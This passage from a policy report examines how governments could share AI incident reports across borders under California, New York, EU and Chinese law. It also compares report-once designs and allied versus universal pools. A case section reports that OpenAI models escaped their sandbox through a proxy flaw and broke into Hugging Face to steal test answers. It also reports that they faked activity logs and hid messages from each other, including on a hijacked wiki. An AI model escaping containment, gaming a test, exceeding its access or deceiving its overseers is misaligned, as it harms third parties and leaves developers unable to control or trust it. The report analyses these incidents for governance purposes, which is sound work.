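California's reports can therefore lawfully reach other countries only through the federal government. SB 53 does not stop a federal agency from passing a report on, although federal secrecy laws then apply. In practice, this lets the federal government decide what other countries learn from the reports. Employees can't easily bypass the federal government, because SB 53's whistleblower protections cover disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but do not mention foreign regulators.

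From 2027, California must also produce an anonymised, aggregated summary of incidents each year for its legislature and governor. Foreign officials will presumably be able to read it. They would learn roughly how many incidents California had reviewed, but probably not enough to check their own systems.

New York's RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, is looser. Under subdivision 5 of the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the office that collects reports may transmit them to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, weighing factors such as the severity of the incident and the need to coordinate. It may, but need not, consider trade secrets and security. It is uncertain whether a foreign ministry is a "governmental entity". New York's separate law on cyber incidents, also published by the New York State Senate, lists the permitted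 recipients, all of them American. The legislature evidently could have written such a list here, which favours reading the term to include foreign governments.

New York would still be bound by Article I, section 10 of the US Constitution, which forbids states to make agreements with foreign powers unless Congress consents. A single emailed report would hardly count as an agreement, but a standing arrangement might. The first Trump administration sued California in 2019 over its carbon market agreement with Quebec, and a federal judge ruled for California in 2020, so such arrangements can survive a legal challenge. An AI agreement would probably attract a lawsuit too. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that a Justice Department task force is already targeting California's AI laws. California's governor ordered agencies to recommend, by mid-November 2026,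 ways of expanding incident reporting. Adding foreign regulators to the list of recipients would be a much bigger step politically than the small change in wording suggests.

Article 78 of the EU AI Act sets the confidentiality rules for reports that developers send to the AI Office under Article 55. Officials must protect trade secrets, source code, security interests and the conduct of investigations. But paragraph 5 lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have a confidentiality arrangement that guarantees adequate protection. Paragraph 4 leaves officials free to issue warnings, including across borders. EU officials could therefore warn Japan's government about a dangerous model immediately, and send the confidential file once an arrangement was in place.

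Paragraph 5 refers only to "regulatory authorities", and most AI safety institutes don't regulate anyone. Read strictly, the paragraph gives the Commission no power to send a confidential report to Britain's AI Security Institute or to CAISI, whose staff may be best able to understand it. Paragraph 2 requires authorities to delete data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it, but members of a pool would want to keep records for years and use them for new purposes. They could keep anonymised versions, or include learning from incidents in the original purpose.

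Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises Article 78 for failing to separate public disclosure from confidential disclosure to regulators. Publishing a company's secrets can hurt it commercially, but a regulator that receives them has to keep them confidential. The criticism is fair when applied to companies resisting their own regulators. It has less force across borders, since paragraph 5 is based on the assumption that foreign regulators can keep a secret, though it doesn't define adequate protection. According to the European Commission's *Recital 167*, the confidentiality duties are meant to let authorities cooperate with trust.

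### Secrets, personal data and export licences

Even a recipient that the law permits may not get the whole report. Under section 1905 of title 18 of the US Code, a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority commits a crime. An agency that wanted to send AI companies' secrets abroad would need either authority like the FDA's or the companies' consent. Consent is often easier to get than such authority when a company wants foreign governments' help, as it might after a theft of model weights.

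Incident reports can also contain personal data, especially if they include users' conversations with a chatbot. Under Articles 44 to 49 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, an authority can send personal data abroad only on certain grounds. The simplest is a Commission decision that the destination protects data adequately. The Commission has made one for Britain but not for China. Its decision for the United States applies only to companies that join a certification scheme, so it doesn't cover transfers to CAISI. Article 46 also allows transfers under a binding agreement between public authorities or an arrangement that a data protection authority has approved, and Article 49 allows some transfers for important reasons of public interest. The AI Office follows a separate regulation for EU institutions, which has similar rules.

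Privacy law is probably the easiest barrier to overcome, because other developers rarely need to know who typed a prompt. Officials can delete names and account numbers, but they would also have to read the conversations to remove identifying details, since people tell chatbots where they work and what illnesses they have. A report about a teenager harmed by a companion chatbot is harder to anonymize, because the personal details may explain how the harm happened.

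Export controls apply to knowledge as well as goods. Under section 734.13 of the US Export Administration Regulations, sending controlled technology abroad is an export, even by email, and may require a licence depending on the content and the destination. Controlled technology includes some know-how for producing dangerous pathogens and toxins. The EU has comparable rules in Regulation 2021/821. Both systems generally exempt published information, so officials could send a description of what a model did without a licence if the press had already reported the same facts.

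Classified material usually comes with an originator's veto: the recipient needs the consent of the government that supplied the information before passing it on. The agreement between Japan and South Korea contains such a veto. EU product law has a similar rule for unclassified information. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, in the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, an authority needs the "prior agreement" of the authority that supplied confidential information before disclosing it. Article 78(3) of the AI Act requires only prior consultation, and mainly protects information about sensitive systems used by police, border and immigration authorities.

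A veto over who else sees a report makes governments more willing to share, because they keep some control over a report they can't take back. It also slows a pool down. If analysts combine incidents from three countries into one warning, all three may have to approve each new reader, and one government could block the warning to protect its own company. A pool could reduce this problem by having each sender submit, along with the full report, a short version that members may forward without asking.

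Public-records laws in the receiving country are the last of these barriers. California, New York and Illinois exempt incident reports from their own disclosure laws, but those exemptions don't bind the British government. British officials would have to rely on section 27 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which protects confidential information from other states unless the public interest favours release. EU institutions must refuse access under Article 4 of Regulation 1049/2001 if disclosure would undermine public security or international relations. Both exemptions look strong enough to protect reports of serious incidents, but they are weaker for routine incidents that would merely embarrass a company. Routine incidents would probably make up most of a pool.

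### Getting a report out of China

Article 36 of China's Data Security Law of 2021 bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without the approval of the competent Chinese authorities. Those authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Article 41 of China's Personal Information Protection Law imposes the same condition on personal data. A foreign AI safety institute is not obviously a law enforcement body, but a Chinese developer that sent it a report without approval would risk breaking the law.

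China's State Secrets Law, revised in 2024, covers science and technology as well as defence. Under Article 37, government bodies must follow official procedures before providing state secrets abroad. Article 36 could matter more for a pool, because it requires these bodies to tighten their control of data that becomes a state secret once combined with other data. A year of reports on every Chinese frontier model could qualify as a secret, even if a single report about a faulty chatbot would be harmless.

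China also collects incident reports. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report cyber incidents above a set severity to the authorities, in some cases within an hour. Wei and Heim note that providers of generative AI must separately report illegal content. China's rules on software flaws deal more explicitly with sharing information abroad. Article 9 of the 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities forbids anyone to give details of an unpublished flaw to organisations or individuals abroad, other than the product's supplier. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba's cloud company told the American foundation behind Log4j, a widely used piece of software, about a severe flaw. The rules allowed this, but the company had not promptly told China's industry ministry, which suspended a partnership with it for six months.

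These laws restrict companies much more than they restrict the Chinese government, which can approve whatever it wants to send. For a foreign government, asking Beijing is therefore usually the only lawful way to get a Chinese incident report. US federal officials similarly control whether reports from California can be sent abroad. But American companies, journalists and researchers can publish a great deal about an incident without permission, while their Chinese counterparts have much less freedom.

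### One biological weapon report, sent to three capitals

Suppose a man in San Diego makes a toxin with expert help from a frontier model, releases it in a railway station and seriously injures 60 people. SB 53 covers harm from this kind of risk, so the developer has to report the attack to the Office of Emergency Services.

California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. A report that short would contain little to remove, but other governments would learn very little from it. Suppose the developer also submits the conversation, the method the man used to get past the safeguards and an explanation of why they failed.

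California passes everything to the federal government, which decides what to send abroad. It has exchanged classified information with Britain under a standing agreement since 1961 and with the EU under one signed in 2007. It has no such agreement with China. The likely result, assuming that federal officials want to share as much as they lawfully can, is this:

| Part of the report | London | Brussels | Beijing |
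|---|---|---|---|
| Date, place and type of harm | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer and model version | Yes | Yes | Yes, if public or if the developer agrees |
| Advice on protecting other models | Yes | Yes | Yes, in general terms |
| The man's identity | To the police, if he has British links | To the police of a member state, if he has links there | Removed |
| How he got past the safeguards | To named specialists | To named specialists at the AI Office | Removed |
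| Why the safeguards failed | With the developer's consent or a law permitting it | With the developer's consent or a law permitting it | Removed |
| The model's instructions for making the toxin | Only in a classified annex, with any export licence | Normally removed | Removed |

The last row is the strictest because the Biological Weapons Convention applies as well as export controls. Under Article III, governments must not help any state to make such weapons. Britain has government scientists with the clearance and equipment to assess the instructions. The AI Office could judge whether the developer had met its obligations without seeing the instructions, so sending them to Brussels would add risk for little benefit.

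The Chinese government would receive perhaps half a page. It would learn that an American model had given expert help in a toxin attack, how many people were hurt, and that developers should test their own models for the same weakness. That is enough for Chinese officials to ask developers in China to run the tests. But the report would leave out the method used on the American model, so they could not tell whether it also worked on a Chinese one. This could also endanger people in other countries where Chinese models are in use. U.S. federal officials could send the method later if developers found a reliable fix, but they might reasonably refuse if it still worked on American models.

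London could not forward its fuller version to Brussels, or to the other members of the Network, without American consent. But if the developer also had to report the attack directly to the EU's AI Office, the Office would have its own copy, and the American conditions would not apply to it.

### Can the recipient punish the company?

A company that files a report in California has to consider who else might act on it. SB 53 does not prevent officials from using a report against the company that filed it, and it places no conditions on a foreign government that obtains a copy. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office could use a report from Washington to decide which questions to ask the developer. The developer's lawyers would then have a good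 reason to disclose as little as possible in the short description filed in California.

Evidence from medicine suggests that this fear affects reporting. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in court. Surveys are weak evidence of what people actually do, and AI companies may behave differently from doctors, but the result is unsurprising.

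Accountability has benefits too. Wei and Heim cite a study of American states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Consumer complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. A government whose citizens were poisoned with a model's help is also unlikely to promise the developer immunity. The realistic aim is to limit how the recipient may use the shared report, while leaving it free to investigate with its own powers.

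Existing rules show several ways to write such a clause. The strictest is section 91.25 of the US aviation regulations, which bars the Federal Aviation Administration from using reports made to NASA, or information derived from them, in enforcement, except for information about accidents or crimes. Section 681e of title 6 of the US Code is narrower. It bars American governments from using information about a cyber incident to regulate a company if they obtained it solely through the company's report to the federal cybersecurity agency, unless the report also satisfies a regulator's own requirements. Agencies can still act on the same facts if they find them elsewhere.

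In European aviation, Article 15 of Regulation 376/2014 already forbids EU member states to use occurrence reports to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose other than aviation safety. The EU can impose this rule on 27 countries because it legislates for all of them. Governments without a common legislature could use a condition like the one in Article 28 of the cybercrime convention, which lets a state bar the recipient from using the material it supplies in other investigations or proceedings.

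For AI incidents, a ban on using the shared report as evidence seems better than a broader ban that also covers information derived from it. Under the broader ban, a company might protect itself from foreign penalties by reporting first, because a regulator can't easily prove that it would have investigated anyway. The narrower ban protects the company less, because the AI Office could read the American report and then demand the same facts under Article 91 of the AI Act, though it would still have to establish those facts itself. Neither ban should cover deliberate concealment or serious crime.

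The clause also has to bind people outside the agency that signs it. An AI safety institute that signs a memorandum cannot commit its country's prosecutors, and no ministry can stop injured people from suing unless a law allows it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on access to frontier AI and cyber security, calls for liability protection for developers that disclose AI-enabled attacks, along with secure channels for sharing attackers' methods. *AI Security Priorities* proposes research on safe harbours, which are rules that protect people who share in good faith, partly because private contracts can also prevent sharing. Each receiving country would have to pass its own protections, because a company protected in California and Britain could still be sued in France on the basis of the same report.

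Such a promise would be hardest to enforce between rivals. A Chinese regulator could exclude an American model from the market on general security grounds without mentioning the report that prompted the decision, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese model. The company would have no document to challenge in court. Its main protection would be whatever information officials had removed from the report before sending it.

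## Reporting one incident to many governments, 2025–2026

A frontier developer that has a serious incident may have to report it to several authorities, each with its own form, threshold and deadline. Wei and Heim found that only China and the European Union required incident reports on general-purpose AI in July 2025. California followed in January 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. The deadlines range from one hour to 15 days.

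### What a developer must report, and when

| Rule | What triggers a report | Who receives it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A serious incident involving a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay" |
| EU code of practice, for developers that sign it | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The AI Office | 2 days |
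| | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | | 5 days |
| | A death | | 10 days |
| | Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | The Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | The same incidents as in California | An authority in each state | 72 hours in New York |
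| China's rules on cyber incidents and generative AI | Cyber incidents above a set severity; illegal content | Chinese authorities | Within an hour for some cyber incidents |

The code of practice is a voluntary way of meeting the AI Act's duties, and it specifies a number of days where the Act uses a vague phrase. A signatory must also update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, then send a final report within 60 days. The European Commission published a template for these reports in November 2025. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by act legal, explains that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

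The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of 8 July, has since amended the AI Act and postponed many duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. It did not delay the rules for general-purpose models. The AI Office began enforcing those rules on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). For the year before that, the AI Office could receive reports but could not fine a developer that failed to send one.

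### What happened at Hugging Face

The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is the best public test of these rules, because Hugging Face and OpenAI have both described it and agree on the main events. OpenAI (2026) confirmed that its models were responsible. It had been measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, with the usual filters against cyberattacks switched off. The models had no direct internet access, but they could install software through an internal proxy. They found a previously unknown flaw in the proxy and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them.

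Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July, before it knew whose models were responsible. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials but did not tamper with public models. The company counted more than 17,000 recorded events. The California Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) dates the activity to 9–13 July. OpenAI identified the models as its own on 21 July and added a week later that they had also used four accounts on four other services.

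The accounts conflict on when OpenAI found out. In July it wrote that its own security team had discovered the anomalous activity. California's attorney general sued the company in November, and the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only from Hugging Face, days later. Both could be true if staff had noticed odd behaviour without realising that it had reached another company. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, agents were already using the proxy to send each other messages in May, and they compromised it in early July, which caused an outage.

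Reporting deadlines run from when a developer discovers an incident or learns that its model was involved. If a five-day deadline ran from the early July outage, it would have passed before Hugging Face published anything. If it ran from when Hugging Face contacted OpenAI, OpenAI would have had until some time after 16 July.

### Who had to know, and who did

| Authority | Did OpenAI have to report? | What happened |
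|---|---|---|
| California's Office of Emergency Services | No, according to the office | OpenAI published its own account |
| New York and Illinois | No, their laws were not yet in force | No report was due |
| EU AI Office | Probably, though lawyers disagree | OpenAI disclosed the breach to it |
| Police and other authorities | No AI law required it | Hugging Face reported the breach to law enforcement, and OpenAI said it had contacted law enforcement and other authorities |
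| Governments elsewhere | No known duty | None has announced that it received a report |

At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of California's Office of Emergency Services said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody was hurt, so it could qualify only as a model deceiving its developer. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) examine the conditions for that category and find each one uncertain. The models got around OpenAI's controls, but in July it was unclear whether they had tried to hide it. The law also requires a higher catastrophic risk, which a break-in with limited damage hardly shows.

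KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives a simpler reason, that SB 53 excludes safety evaluations. But the law excludes only evaluations designed to produce the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. The evidence of deception also became stronger after the hearing. In late August the research group METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. The question of catastrophic risk would remain, but the state's answer looks weaker than it did on 10 August. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would have raised the same doubts.

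The case for a report is stronger under EU law. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. One difficulty is that Article 55 applies only once a developer has put a model on the market, and OpenAI never intended to release the research model that did most of the hacking. But GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and it was publicly available by the end of July. If the research model had acted alone, OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the Act didn't apply at all, even though a developer's unreleased models are often its most capable.

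The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews reported that the office had found voluntary disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient, and so had questioned OpenAI about the breach and Anthropic about a model that got into three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) summarises the Euronews report and notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

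As the victim, Hugging Face also had reporting duties. If the intruder had reached personal data covered by the GDPR, for example, the company would normally have had 72 hours to tell a data protection authority. When it published its disclosure, it was still checking whether the breach affected customer or partner data. One authority could therefore have received Hugging Face's report several days before another received the developer's, with nothing in either report to connect them.

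### Other incidents, other outcomes

OpenAI handled two other incidents differently. In the spring, its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other, making roughly 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. The company then filed an incident report with the Commission, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesman would not say when the report had arrived, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI sent it without undue delay. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* covers the other incident, known as RubyGems. A spokesperson said the AI Office was in contact with OpenAI about it but had received no formal report.

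California did not require a report of either the wiki takeover or the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI has asked the state to change that. In August, it proposed that SB 53 should cover models still in training or testing, and that developers should monitor them for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The proposal would cover the Hugging Face breach but probably not the wiki takeover, because the agents stole nothing there.

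California already has another way to learn about unreleased models. Cal OES's online reporting page, *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, also accepts periodic summaries of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. OpenAI might have mentioned agents sending each other messages in May in a summary, if it had considered that a catastrophic risk.

### Three ways to report once

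Under a report-once arrangement, a company files one report that satisfies several authorities or reaches them all. Governments have built these arrangements mainly for cyberattacks and failures at banks, and three designs are in use or under discussion.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for incident reports, in the data and cybersecurity part of its Digital Omnibus package. A hospital hit by ransomware may now have to report the same attack to a cyber authority under NIS2 and to a data protection authority under the GDPR. Under the proposal, it would enter the facts once on a site run by ENISA, which would pass them to the authorities responsible under each law. Those authorities would keep their powers to investigate. The site would also take reports under EU rules for financial firms, digital identity services and operators of critical infrastructure.

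The Commission did not include the AI Act in its proposed entry point, so a developer would still have to report to the AI Office separately. The regulation adopted in July 2026 did not create the entry point, since it amended only the EU's rules on AI, aviation and machinery. The proposal allows 18 months after the law takes effect to get the entry point running, so even if the law had passed in December 2026, companies could not count on using it before the middle of 2028.

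The EU's Cyber Resilience Act already provides a legal basis for a narrower portal. Under the Act, makers of software and connected devices had to start reporting severe incidents and actively exploited flaws on 11 September 2026. They file through a platform that ENISA runs, which notifies ENISA and one national CERT at the same time. That CERT then passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is sold. An international AI portal would have to do something similar, but these CERTs all work under the same EU law.

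Under mutual recognition, the second design, an authority accepts a report made to another authority instead of requiring a separate one. The California Legislature provided for this in SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its standards for incident reporting are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal standard then satisfies California's requirement by following it, and breaks California law if it doesn't. The office has little to designate so far, because the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI.

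The federal standard does not have to require that California receive a copy of an incident report, so the state could lose its own record of the incident just to spare a developer one short form. Congress avoided this problem in a 2022 law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure. Companies covered by the law must report a major incident to CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours. They are exempt if they give another federal agency substantially similar information within a similar time and that agency has an agreement to share the reports with CISA.

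In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. It recommended common definitions and deadlines and a model form. But companies do not have to report under the 2022 law until a detailed rule from CISA is in place, and the agency moved its target for finishing the rule from October 2025 to May 2026. The department also worked with the European Commission to compare its recommendations with NIS2. The comparison, published in March 2024, covered definitions, deadlines and the contents of reports, but the two did not agree to accept each other's reports.

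The EU uses partial recognition for some high-risk AI systems. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* notes that the same event can trigger reports under several EU laws, and that the AI Act includes rules to limit the overlap. If a provider already has an equivalent reporting duty under another EU law, Article 73 requires a further report only for breaches of fundamental rights. This is sensible because the first regulator, such as one that oversees banks' computer systems, may know very little about discrimination.

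In the third design, authorities share a template but companies still file separately with each of them. The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 and other major financial centres, published such a template, the Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE), in April 2025. A bank with offices in London and Singapore would still report to both regulators, by each one's deadline. It would use the same fields in both reports to describe the incident, its impact and how the bank resolved it, and could add to them as it learned more. The format has a machine-readable version, so software could fill in both forms from one record.

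Regulators may adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none, and the Board planned to review its use in 2027. That flexibility made agreement easier but could cause the same trouble as IODEF's optional fields. The obvious starting points for an AI equivalent are the Commission's template and the OECD's common incident format. California requires so little information that almost any other form would already cover it.

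### How much would a developer save?

If the Hugging Face breach had met every threshold and all the laws had been in force, OpenAI would have had to send first reports to the AI Office and three American states, then updates to the AI Office. That is not much paperwork for a company of its size. Banks have more to gain from a common format, since a large bank may deal with dozens of regulators and have reportable outages every year. Only a few companies build frontier models, and they rarely have to report under the current thresholds.

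A better argument for reporting once is that the engineers who best understand a failure also have to contain it, and in the first few days they can't do that while explaining it to four authorities in four formats. But a single form would not spare them later questions. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI faced requests from the AI Office, demands for records from members of Congress and an investigation by California's attorney general, which none of the three designs would have combined.

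Governments might benefit more than developers, because a portal could deliver a report to countries that the developer has no duty to inform, such as Kenya or Japan. Besides saving paperwork, the portal would then be a form of pooling, or of notification if it worked quickly enough. Companies that support simpler paperwork might well oppose that.

### Theft, haste and withheld reports

A portal that stores reports from every major developer would hold descriptions of unfixed weaknesses. In January 2024 intruders got into a similar government system, a CISA tool that held chemical plants' security plans and vulnerability assessments. CISA found no evidence that they had taken data, but it had to warn the people and companies affected. A portal could reduce the danger by encrypting each report for its recipients and deleting its own copy after delivery, but it could not then be used to find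 patterns across incidents, which is a main reason to collect them. Filing separately with each government also has risks, because every additional office that keeps a copy is another place to steal it from, though a theft from one office would expose less than a theft from a shared portal.

Combining reports can also make the shortest deadline apply to everyone. A developer that sent one report to all the Western authorities in the first table would usually have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline, even though California allows 15 days. If China joined, some reports would be due within an hour. OpenAI announced only on 21 July that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so a full report on 14 July might have left out that fact, the most important one.

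The usual remedy is to send a short notice first and details later. Arnold and Llerena suggest this for cases where rapid reporting would interfere with fixing the problem. They think only a small number of severe incidents need a rapid response from the police and others, and that an event like the Hugging Face breach could wait longer. That may be too relaxed, because the models had used accounts on other companies' services and those companies needed to know promptly. But they needed only a warning and a list of compromised accounts, which OpenAI could send without explaining why its models had escaped.

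The most serious objection, at least between countries, is that the first recipient can hold a report back. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the CERT that first receives a report may delay passing it on for cybersecurity reasons. This is defensible when a flaw has no patch, and EU law limits how the CERT can use this power. A government with a leading AI company to protect would be more tempted to withhold reports and would probably face weaker limits. Arnold and Llerena worry about the same problem inside the United States, where some state laws restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of models. They argue that the information is much less useful if it stays in a state agency that lacks the expertise to act on it.

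A portal could send every copy at the same moment, so that no government went first. States would have to agree in advance on who was entitled to which reports, and their confidentiality laws would have to allow the sharing. Mutual recognition is riskier, because the second authority gives up its right to its own report and depends on the first to share. California can sue a developer that breaks the federal standard it promised to follow, but a country that relied on another government's report would have no similar legal recourse against that government.

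A shared template with separate filing therefore looks like the best starting point for AI authorities, even though it saves developers the least work. It needs no central store, each authority keeps its own deadline, and no government can block another's copy. Its main weakness is that it helps only authorities that already have a legal right to a report. The template should also include a reference number shared by every report on the same incident, which current forms lack. With that number, an official reading Hugging Face's account of an unknown intruder could have found OpenAI's account of its missing agents as soon as that report arrived.

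## Allied pools and universal membership

Governments that adopt a common template still have to decide who may receive the completed reports. Allies can share sensitive details with each other, but a pool limited to them leaves out China and most of the countries where AI could harm people. A pool open to every country would include them, but each member would contribute only what it was willing to show a rival.

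### The arguments for each

The argument for an allied pool is that governments can share more with allies they already trust to protect their secrets. A government that expects a rival's intelligence service to read its report will take out the explanation of how a safeguard failed, which is the part other developers most need. A small group can also start sooner, and its members will notice if one of them stops contributing. The United States rejects control by global bodies but still works with its allies, so it might give more to a small pool than to a universal one.

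The best-known supporters of an allied approach run AI companies. At a closed lunch during the G7 summit in June 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led alliance to set rules for AI, according to *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* (Constantin, 2026). The government leaders made no binding commitments. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had argued that democracies should secure a lead in AI and then share its benefits with countries that joined them. Neither proposal was about incident reports, but the same reasoning would make access to a pool a benefit of joining.

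Supporters of wider membership argue that a pool should include the countries that face the risk, whether or not they are allies. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, favour regular exchanges between American and Chinese technical experts on cyberattacks, weapons and unreliable models. These exchanges would not involve trading concessions, because each side would benefit from managing the risks better whatever the other did. The Future Society recommends that multilateral institutions develop or encourage shared incident repositories, so that governments can spot emerging cross-border patterns of harm before the harm spreads.

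Supporters of allied pools and supporters of universal membership are mostly talking about different parts of a report. A bare warning can safely go to most countries, but a working method for defeating safeguards can safely go to very few. The two sides disagree most about the material in between, such as an explanation of why a safeguard failed, which helps foreign developers repair their own models but also helps foreign attackers break other developers' models.

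### What allies are known to share

The Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States, have the strongest arrangements for sharing secrets. In April 2024 security agencies from all five countries published *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which advises organisations on protecting AI systems obtained from others, including the model weights. In May 2025 agencies from four of the countries published advice on protecting AI data. Neither document records particular incidents. The agencies may well exchange incident records in secret, since they would obviously be interested in a foreign state's theft of a model, but they would have much less reason to exchange reports about chatbots harming teenagers.

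The G7 has more groups that could discuss an AI incident than procedures for sharing information about one. On 20 October 2026, its digital ministers discussed how to coordinate the sharing of information about frontier models' risks and incidents. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* that the French chair's statement presented the G7 as a suitable forum for like-minded countries to coordinate. The statement listed four existing groups, for digital ministries, cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and foreign ministries. An AI agent that emptied bank accounts in several countries could concern all four. The ministers considered adding a high-level group to coordinate the four in serious, fast-moving situations, but did not decide to create one.

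Financial authorities may be the first to set up an allied pool. In June, G7 leaders called for financial regulators, banks and technology companies to share information, according to MLex's *G7 leaders urge financial regulator coordination to tackle AI risks* (2026). In October, Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, said the G7 intended to rehearse its response to AI risks in finance, though EconoTimes' *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2026) notes that officials had not announced a date. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has also discussed a new AI safety organisation with his counterparts, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026).

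Agreements between pairs of AI safety institutes mostly concern testing. According to the ITU, the American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to hold joint exercises in attacking models and to share evaluation datasets. Canada and Britain renewed a partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026 (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2026). No government has publicly described using any of these agreements to send an ally the record of a particular AI incident.

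The most explicit statement on incidents came from a more mixed group of governments and AI companies, which signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November 2026. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) covers "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and early signs of serious harm. Signatories recognise the value of sharing timely information about these between governments, between companies, and between the two. But they agreed only that it was worth exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover. The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

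Nine governments signed: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The United States and China did not, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did, so the group might still receive reports about American models directly from the companies. Each company would be free to decide what to send.

### Why China is outside the Network

The founding documents of the international network of AI safety institutes do not explain China's absence, and MacCarthy and Schonander call it unfortunate without giving a reason. China is absent partly because it did not take part in the leaders' session in Seoul that launched the idea in May 2024, and it had no equivalent institute when the members first met that November. Rivalry probably explains why the members have not invited it since. The American institute now takes part in the network partly to counter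 "authoritarian influence", which would be awkward if Chinese officials were also members.

China announced its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes in February 2025, on the sidelines of an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) as a coalition of existing institutions. It is based at Tsinghua University and includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award.

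CnAISDA mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test frontier models itself, though several of its members do. Its leaders have credibly claimed government support, but Singer and colleagues found the exact relationship unclear. That relationship matters for incident reporting because a foreign institute needs to know whether its contact can get an answer from a Chinese developer and permission to send it abroad. CnAISDA could probably find the right expert to read a foreign warning, but it is much less clear that it could send a warning back.

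China already belongs to networks that share information about incidents. In APCERT, its national CERT works on cyberattacks with those of Australia, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. All four countries also belong to the AI institutes' network, where they cooperate with the United States on AI.

### Which countries would have anything to contribute?

A pool can hold only what its members collect at home. A study published in November 2026 assessed how well 24 countries were prepared to do this. Zeng Yi of Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the study for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. More than 50 experts had discussed its plan at a symposium in March, according to the World Internet Conference (2026). Contributors included Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent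 as well as European researchers.

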